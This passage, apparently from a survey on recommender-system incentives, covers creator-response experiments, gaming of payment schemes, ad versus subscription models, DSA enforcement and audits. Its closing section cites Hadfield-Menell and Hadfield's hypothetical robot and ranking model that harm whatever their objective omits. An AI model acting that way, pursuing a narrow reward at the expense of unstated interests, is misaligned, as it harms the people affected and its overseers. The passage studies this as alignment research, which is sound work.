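What creators see in their own feeds can also affect how much they post. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a platform that hid some very popular creators from a random 10% of users for eight days in January 2021. In a sample of 100,000 people who both watched and posted, those with the changed feed watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more. Likes, comments and shares per uploaded video didn't change significantly. People may have uploaded more because they had more time to make videos or because seeing less famous creators encouraged them, but the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

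*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of one third of them by 16. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, compared with 269 for the others. But the median was 8 in both groups, so the boost did little for a typical user. In the following two weeks, boosted users spent about six more minutes on Twitter, an increase of 1%. They also wrote more tweets and liked more of other people's tweets.

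The boosted users made up only about 0.8% of active users, so they took few views from the control group, which makes the comparison more reliable. But the effect would disappear if Twitter boosted everyone equally. Mummalaneni and colleagues recommend directing extra engagement to the users who respond most, usually long-standing members who no longer visit regularly. That would increase time on the site, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would make those people or their readers better off.

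Srinivasan (2023) found that producers more than doubled their output for a month after a post went viral. He also ran an experiment on Reddit in which bots added AI-written comments to random posts. The comments increased output, with the effect depending on their quality, and initial attention had a much larger effect than additional attention. Yao and colleagues report that when Instagram sent more traffic to its most popular creators, less prominent ones often became less active. An experiment that tracks only the favoured creators would miss this decline.

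| Experiment | Volume | Quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 13–20% more creators posted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hu, Huang and Zhang | 5.87% more videos | Only likes, comments and shares per view | Only watch time, in a separate test |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2.71% more videos | Only likes, comments and shares per video | Only watch time |
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | More tweets | Not measured | Not measured |

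Creators respond to both money and attention, but none of these experiments showed that users benefited. A platform could test for a benefit by announcing a scheme in one of two separate markets, running it for at least three months, and surveying randomly chosen viewers in both. It should also have people judge the quality of videos from both markets without knowing which market each came from.

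### What happened to schemes after launch

The histories of real schemes have no control groups, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. But they cover years instead of weeks, which gave creators time to learn the rules.

Facebook's 2018 ranking change gave publishers more exposure when their posts drew comments, reshares and reactions. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. The documents also include an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that the change had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook therefore heard about the problem from people who were adapting to the rule and disliked the result. It later cut the weight on reshares and, separately, on angry reactions.

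Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service for e-books, changed its proxy more openly. When it launched in 2014, independent authors received a share of a monthly fund each time a subscriber borrowed a book and read 10% of it. A 30-page pamphlet earned its author as much after three pages as a 300-page novel did after 30, so authors had reason to write very short books or split long ones into parts. Writers of long books objected. In July 2015 Amazon began paying for each page read, counting only the first time a subscriber read it.

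Some authors then filled their books with old material and put a link at the front that sent readers to the end. Amazon's software could count the skipped pages as read. At roughly half a cent per page, a 3,000-page file could earn about $15 from one reader. Other authors complained, since every false page reduced their share of the fund. In 2016 Amazon limited payment to 3,000 pages per reader for each book, and in 2018 it restricted bonus material to about 10% of a book. Paying per page tied rewards to reading more closely than paying per borrow, but only if Amazon could measure reading.

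YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their longer videos. It used to allow mid-video adverts only in videos of at least ten minutes, and many creators padded their videos to just over that length. In 2020 YouTube lowered the minimum to eight minutes, which reduced the padding needed but still gave creators a reason to aim for a particular length.

Since 2023, YouTube has pooled advertising revenue from Shorts, its short videos, and divided it largely by views, which makes copying a popular clip an easy way to earn money. In March 2025 it started counting a view whenever a Short begins to play, but kept a stricter count for payments. In July 2025 it clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos do not qualify for payment. *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 YouTube also changed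 the ranking to favour original Shorts and reduce the reach of unaltered copies. Channels that mainly re-upload other people's videos will probably lose exposure and therefore income, even though the payment formula is the same.

TikTok's first Creator Fund, launched in 2020, divided a fixed amount of money among creators according to views and other measures. Creators complained that their earnings per view fell as more people joined. In its main Western markets, TikTok replaced the fund with a programme that pays only for original videos longer than one minute and doesn't count very short or fraudulent views. The new programme excludes many low-effort clips, but it also gives a creator with a good 40-second video a reason to stretch it past one minute.

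X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. It based their pay on the adverts that paying subscribers saw among the replies to their posts, which gave creators an obvious reason to provoke arguments. X soon stopped paying for posts that users had corrected with a Community Note. In late 2024 it replaced the advert count with engagement from paying subscribers, but an angry reply from a subscriber can still count. In August 2026 X changed how its ranking treats replies, which addressed the same weakness through exposure instead of pay.

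### Warning signs

Platforms can look for gaming before creators or journalists complain. Signs of gaming can have innocent explanations, so the platform should investigate before punishing anyone.

1. **The metric rises while surveys or retention fall.** This is the most direct evidence that the proxy has separated from user welfare. The survey should cover random viewers and have no effect on pay, since creators will otherwise try to influence it. A platform should always keep at least one good measure out of the formula for this reason.

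2. **Measures that used to move together separate.** If views rise by 20% and the number of people who finish a video stays the same, creators may have improved their thumbnails and nothing else. A new audience can have the same effect, so the platform should compare viewers with similar histories.

3. **Creators bunch just above a payment threshold.** Suppose pay starts at 60 seconds, and the number of videos of other lengths suggests that there should be about 1,000 in each five-second band. If the platform finds 500 in the band just below a minute and 1,500 in the band just above, about 500 creators have probably stretched their videos. That may be harmless if the change is only a few seconds. Surveying viewers of videos in the crowded band will reveal whether the extra time is padding.

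4. **Content becomes more uniform.** Creators may copy the same title, opening or length because the formula rewards it. They may also be responding to a real fashion, so the platform should check whether viewers are satisfied and whether small groups of users have less to watch.

5. **Payments move to unusual accounts.** New accounts that earn a lot from many nearly identical uploads deserve an audit, as do creators whose views come from a small set of viewers who watch little else.

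6. **Honest creators complain.** A shared fund gives them a strong reason to report cheating, as it did on Kindle Unlimited. Some will report rivals who have simply done better, so a complaint should lead to an audit and not directly to a penalty.

### When to revise the scheme

A platform should withhold payment when it finds fake accounts or copied videos, but these don't necessarily mean the formula is wrong. It should revise the formula when creators who follow the rules earn more by serving users worse.

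After launch, a platform can keep testing its pay rate by offering slightly different rates in separate markets. As in the earlier test, it checks whether each extra unit of the metric is worth more to users than the rate. Suppose it pays $2 per thousand views, and a small increase in the rate produces extra views worth $1.20 per thousand to users, as estimated from surveys, with a margin of error from $0.80 to $1.60. Even the highest estimate is below $2, so the platform should lower the rate or change the metric. If the range were $0.80 to $2.40, it should collect more data first.

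A sensible rule is to revise the formula when the whole range is below the pay rate in two successive tests, each long enough for creators to respond. Three months per test is a reasonable starting point. One bad month could reflect an election or a holiday, and changing the formula every month discourages creators from investing in work that takes longer. If a warning sign suggests serious harm, such as false medical advice, the platform should suspend rewards for that kind of content while it tests.

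The platform should revise the part of the scheme that the evidence shows is at fault. If video lengths bunch at one minute, pay should rise gradually between, say, 40 and 80 seconds. If survey scores fall across all lengths, the metric itself probably needs less weight. The platform should try the new formula in one market first, and tell creators about it before they start the work it will reward.

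## Giving the platform a reason to serve user welfare

Creators respond to the rewards a platform sets, and the platform responds to rewards too. It is an agent whose principals are its users and also the public, because a feed can harm people who never open the app. A scheme that makes users better off may not last if it lowers profit. Facebook, for example, demoted posts that users thought were "bad for the world", then weakened the demotion because it led people to open the app less often.

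### When serving users pays

Retention gives a platform its most direct reason to care about users. Suppose it earns $1 a month from each user and keeps 95% of its users each month. The average user stays 20 months and brings in $20. A more compulsive feed would earn more per month but lower retention to 94%, which shortens the average stay to 16.7 months. The change loses money unless it raises monthly revenue per user by more than 20%. But a manager who judges it on the first three months would approve any increase above about 1%.

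If people return out of habit, or because their friends are there, retention stays at 95% and the compulsive feed is more profitable. Weak alternatives have a similar effect. In the first worked example for Kleinberg and colleagues' session model, the time a user spends on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere. The platform can then stretch sessions to almost 15 items before she quits. If a better rival raises the value of her time to 2, the limit falls to 7.5. In both cases the platform can leave her with almost no gain over her best alternative, so competition helps her mainly by improving that alternative.

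What a platform gains from those extra items depends on how it earns money. Adverts earn it something on each item, while a fee per session can be at most what the session is worth to the user, which is 10 when no item is moreish and less otherwise. A platform that can use both will add moreishness only if an item earns more from adverts than the user's time is worth. The fee gives the platform a reason to create value for users, but also lets it charge them for all of that value.

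### Advertising and subscriptions

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) studies a different harm, which advertising causes by influencing what people buy. In their model, a firm pays a platform to advertise a product that suits some users and not others. An advert gives each viewer a good or bad impression of the product, which is useful information, but takes time away from entertainment. Sophisticated users know how often adverts make an unsuitable product look good. Naive users underestimate this, partly because they don't realise how closely platforms target adverts.

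Suppose the product suits half of all users. The advert makes a good impression on 60% of the people it suits and 40% of those it doesn't, but naive users think it impresses only 20% of the second group. After a good impression, a sophisticated user puts the chance that the product suits her at 60%, while a naive user puts it at 75%. After a bad impression, their estimates are 40% and 33%. Good and bad impressions are equally common, so the average estimate stays at 50% among sophisticated users but rises to 54% among naive ones. Adverts therefore increase total demand only through naive users.

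To see the effect on welfare, suppose half the users are naive. A user who believes the product will suit her with probability $\pi$ buys $12\pi - p$ units at price $p$, and the units cost the firm nothing to make. Each user values the platform's content at 1 more than her best alternative. The platform can either charge everyone a fee of 1 or let users choose between that fee and a free plan with adverts.

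| | Everyone pays the fee | Naive users choose adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the product | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Platform's revenue per user | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Sophisticated user's gain from the product | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Naive user's gain from the product | 4.50 | 3.88 |

Naive users buy too much of the product when it doesn't suit them. Their extra demand also raises the price, which hurts sophisticated users who never see an advert. A naive user thinks the advert's information is worth 3, although acting on it would leave her 0.25 worse off even if the price had not risen. The platform can therefore show her adverts until she has given up about 4 units of entertainment, 3 more than the content's advantage over her alternative.

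If the platform had to choose one plan for everyone, sophisticated users would reject the adverts, advertising would bring in only 0.77 per user, and the platform would choose the fee. Adverts pay here because the platform can separate the two groups. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that advertising wins when adverts give false good impressions often enough, and that both groups are then worse off than if the platform didn't exist. If everyone understood adverts, the platform would choose subscriptions, but users would still be no better off than without it, because the fee would equal the content's full value to them.

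The model fixes the content and the time people spend on the platform, so it can't show whether a subscription service would choose better videos. It also assumes that all users value the content equally, so the fee excludes nobody, but in practice a fee would exclude many people who are happy to watch a few adverts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a nine-year Facebook experiment in which the typical user's dislike of adverts came to less than 10% of the benefit of using the site. They take this to mean that the main harm comes through purchases and prices, but the result is also consistent with adverts doing little harm overall.

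Models of AI chatbots reach mixed conclusions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that a cap on advertising can help consumers, but that slightly tightening the cap raises the sum of consumer surplus and platform profit only if adverts make the answers much worse. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) finds that maximising revenue and maximising welfare lead to the same choices unless the difference in revenue is small. These choices can still harm users, because welfare in that model includes revenue and users' gains and losses are limited, so a large enough gain in revenue outweighs any loss to users.

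Chen, Li and Preuss compare an ad-funded platform with a welfare planner and find that advertising also does harm by taking audiences away from small subjects.

### Whether competition helps

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two platforms competing for the same users. If adverts carry little information, competition removes both adverts and fees, and users keep the value of the content. If adverts are informative enough, competition still drives fees to zero, but both platforms advertise heavily to naive users. A rival can't attract these users by cutting adverts, because they overvalue the information in adverts. Naive users see fewer adverts than under a monopoly, but more than is good for them.

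Software agents could make competition more effective by comparing platforms on each user's behalf. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which, for each request, a user's agent asks every platform for an item, compares the platforms' descriptions and picks an item. Platforms can exaggerate without penalty, and the agent learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it.

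Suppose a user's usual platform offers items worth 0.6 to her, and three others offer items worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent has no memory, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum value of 1. The agent then picks at random, and the user gets 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 she would get by staying with her usual platform, even though a better one was available.

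The remedy is for the agent to remember how much each platform has overstated the items that this particular user consumed. If $A$ is the claimed value and $r$ the true one, the agent updates its correction $\omega$ for the chosen platform by

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \omega + \eta\,(A - r - \omega)$$

and subtracts the correction from the platform's next claim. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much weight the latest experience gets. With $\eta = 1$, the corrections in the example become 0.4 for the usual platform and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 for the other three once the agent has tried every platform. It can then identify the best one, even though all four still claim a value of 1.

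Learning takes time, because each choice tests only one platform. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user does at least as well on average as on her original platform after

$$T \ge \frac{n\,\Psi}{G - \delta/(2\nu)}$$

interactions. Here $n$ is the number of platforms, $G$ is the average gain she would get if all claims were accurate, and $\nu$ is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. $\Psi$ depends on $\nu$ and the learning rate, and is at most 1 when $\eta = 1$. The remaining term, $\delta$, is the most that the gap between a platform's claims and the true values can vary. With $G = 0.2$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the requirements are as follows.

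| Platforms | Variation in the gap ($\delta$) | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.04 | No guarantee |

A platform can exaggerate a lot without affecting the guarantee, as long as it is consistent. But a real platform's items vary in value by far more than 0.04, so the gap would vary too, even if every description claimed the maximum. The guarantee's condition is therefore too strict for most real markets, although users can still gain without the guarantee.

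Adding poor platforms makes the early period worse. Suppose the original platform is worth 0.5, one newcomer is worth 1 and 18 others are worth nothing. If all of them claim to be worth 1, the user gets an average of at most 0.15 over the first ten interactions.

In simulations with 16 artificial platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, the agent's memory raised the average value users received by 0.048, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with staying on one platform. The average change was still negative after 64 interactions, and about a third of users remained worse off after 4,096. In a second simulation, built from Amazon listings for musical instruments, memory improved the agent's choices but didn't clearly beat staying on one platform. The best item across all 16 platforms was worth only 0.039 more than the best item on the original platform, compared with 0.178 in the artificial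 market. Competition through agents therefore helps most when platforms differ substantially and people use them often.

This approach suits shopping better than video. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes agents that update each user's record of a platform after a purchase, when the buyer can say whether the product was good. An agent that judged videos by how long its user watched would reward the same content as an engagement-based feed, the kind that makes people want more. It would instead have to ask the user what she thought of the videos, at least occasionally. The agent's owner also needs a reason to serve her. An owner that sells placement in the agent's choices has the same conflict of interest as an ad-funded platform.

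### Taxes, liability and European law

A tax on advertising revenue makes other business models more attractive. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a flat tax improves welfare if it is high enough. In the worked example, the platform earns 0.77 per user from adverts and 0.50 from fees when it offers both plans, compared with 1 when everyone pays the fee. It would drop the adverts only if the tax exceeded about 35%. A lower tax would raise money without changing what users see. Austria introduced a 5% tax of this kind in 2020.

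In the same paper, Acemoglu and colleagues show that taxing adverts only above a suitable level, together with subsidies that lower prices and fees, can do better. In the model, a complete ban on adverts would go too far, because a few adverts help people choose. They did not estimate the right rates from data.

Liability targets a harmful design directly. Suppose a feature earns a platform $5 a year per user and does $20 of harm. The platform has a financial reason to remove the feature only if courts make it pay for more than a quarter of the harm. Making it pay that much is difficult when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people, few of them sue, and each has to prove that the design caused her problem.

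A regulator can act without waiting for individual claims. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. These large platforms must assess the risks their systems create (Article 34) and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them (Article 35). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the European Commission has applied these duties to TikTok. The Commission has also issued findings against Meta.

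| Date in 2026 | Platform | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations |
| July | TikTok | Failures in protecting minors |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | Failure to assess and reduce "rabbit holes" of similar, potentially harmful videos |

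All four findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Meta's case concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta must disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

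Autoplay and infinite scroll raise what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, because the next item arrives before the user has decided whether she wants it. A regulator can order a platform to switch off both features without measuring anyone's welfare. The November finding is harder to turn into an order. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to endless repetition of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. But the same kind of ranking also shows more guitar lessons to someone learning the guitar, so TikTok would have to work out which repetition does harm.

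The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. If an addictive feature adds 2% to annual turnover and the case takes three years, the extra revenue equals the largest possible fine, and the company might win and pay no fine at all. An order to change the design can therefore matter more than the fine.

### How a platform can offset a cap

A platform can make up for a limit on one source of profit by changing its recommendations. *Recommendation Design, Pricing, and Regulation* (Marstaller, 2026) shows this for marketplaces such as Amazon and Apple's App Store, which charge sellers a percentage of each sale and decide which products shoppers see first. Without regulation, the platform in the model ranks cheap products as favourably as it can. This forces sellers to compete away their profit margins, but the platform takes the gain through a higher commission, so shoppers benefit little.

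Suppose a regulator caps the commission at 15%. At a price of $20, sellers make 100 sales and the platform earns $300. If the platform gives less weight to price in its ranking, sellers can charge more. At $24 they might make only 90 sales, but the platform would earn $324. The cap has given the platform a reason to promote expensive products, which cancels part of its benefit to shoppers.

Suppose the regulator instead caps the fee at $3 per sale. The platform earns $300 at the lower price and $270 at the higher one, so it prefers the ranking that keeps prices down. Both caps cost the platform the same at the original price, but the fixed fee ties its revenue to the number of sales rather than their value. Marstaller finds that a percentage cap can even leave consumers worse off when the platform has only a few ranking rules to choose from.

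The same reasoning suggests limiting adverts on a video platform per user per day rather than per hour. An hourly limit leaves the platform with a reason to lengthen sessions, since each extra hour allows more adverts. A daily limit removes that reason once the user has seen the maximum number of adverts, although the platform would still benefit if she returned the next day.

*Inflated Recommendations* (2025) also finds that regulation can backfire, sometimes even when the regulator also sets the intermediary's fee optimally. The paper assumes that the firm commits to its recommendation policy, which a real platform may not do.

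### Promises that nobody can check

Every scheme that relies on an announced rule fails if the platform can secretly change the rule. Suppose a platform promises to rank videos by survey scores, and a creator spends three months on a documentary. Once she finishes, the platform can quietly return to ranking by clicks and get both the documentary and the extra advertising revenue. Creators who expect this will make something that takes less work. Users have the same problem when a platform promises to limit how often it tests unfamiliar videos on them.

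A platform with a reputation to lose may keep its word, but only if people are likely to find out when it doesn't. If breaking a promise earns $g$ a month, discovery costs $X$, and the chance of discovery each month is $d$, honesty pays when

$$dX \ge g.$$

A secret change that earns a platform $1 million a month isn't profitable if discovery would cost it $12 million and the chance of discovery is at least one in twelve each month. Users and creators can rarely detect such changes themselves. Each user sees only her own feed, which changes daily, and a creator who loses views can't tell whether the platform changed its rules or a competitor got better.

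Disclosure helps, but publishing code doesn't prove that a platform is running it. When X released its ranking code, one missing switch left Mick unsure whether a penalty was in force. The code also doesn't show what the prediction models have learned. Full disclosure may also help people game the system, though Immorlica and colleagues argue that it would reduce wasted effort.

An auditor with access to the platform's records can check whether the platform follows its rule without publishing the rule. The platform would store each version of its ranking system and give the auditor a dated digital fingerprint of it, so the auditor could detect any later changes. The auditor would then pick past feeds at random and recreate them. If the platform had broken its rule in 5% of feeds, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At a rate of 0.1%, the auditor would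 need about 3,000 feeds for the same chance.

Researchers can also collect feeds from volunteers, as Milli and colleagues did with a browser extension. This doesn't require the platform's cooperation and shows what people actually receive, but it can't establish which rule produced those feeds.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, so it would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor and send the bill to the platform. Audits should also come at unpredictable times, because a platform that knows the date can behave well just before it.

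A platform has to change its weights in response to gaming, so it can't promise to keep them fixed, but it can promise to follow a procedure for changing them. For example, it could fix the goal, give creators three months' notice of ordinary changes, and let an auditor review emergency changes within a week. The auditor could then check whether the platform followed the procedure without having to judge whether each new weight was wise.

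### Why no written objective covers every case

Even a platform that kept every promise would face situations that its promises didn't cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective given to an AI system with a contract between people. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write one. People can't foresee every circumstance, and spelling out those they do foresee takes time and money. Courts also can't verify some outcomes, such as whether an evening of videos left someone better off.

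Their example is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that her employer, a court or her colleagues would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A ranking model does the same to whatever its objective leaves out, such as diversity and community well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

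Adding more terms reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving a system information about the wider results of its work, much as an owner cares about the whole firm and not just one task. For Facebook's feed, that would mean including the many things that users and advertisers, and therefore the company, care about. This could stop the model from damaging the company to get clicks, but it would not align the company with its users where their interests differ.

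Someone therefore has to decide what the objective means when a new case arises. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act work this way. They require platforms to deal with risks but don't list every feature or set any weights. The Commission could apply them to infinite scroll and then to rabbit holes without a new law. But a platform may learn what the duty requires only after years of investigation.

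Economists who study incomplete contracts also recommend giving control to the party whose decisions not covered by the contract most affect the joint result. For a feed, that is usually the platform, whose engineers make many small choices that no regulator could review. But this recommendation is based on the combined gain of the parties to the contract, and a feed also affects people outside the contract. The platform can run the ranking from day to day, while a regulator keeps the power to reopen the objective when users or outsiders are being harmed.
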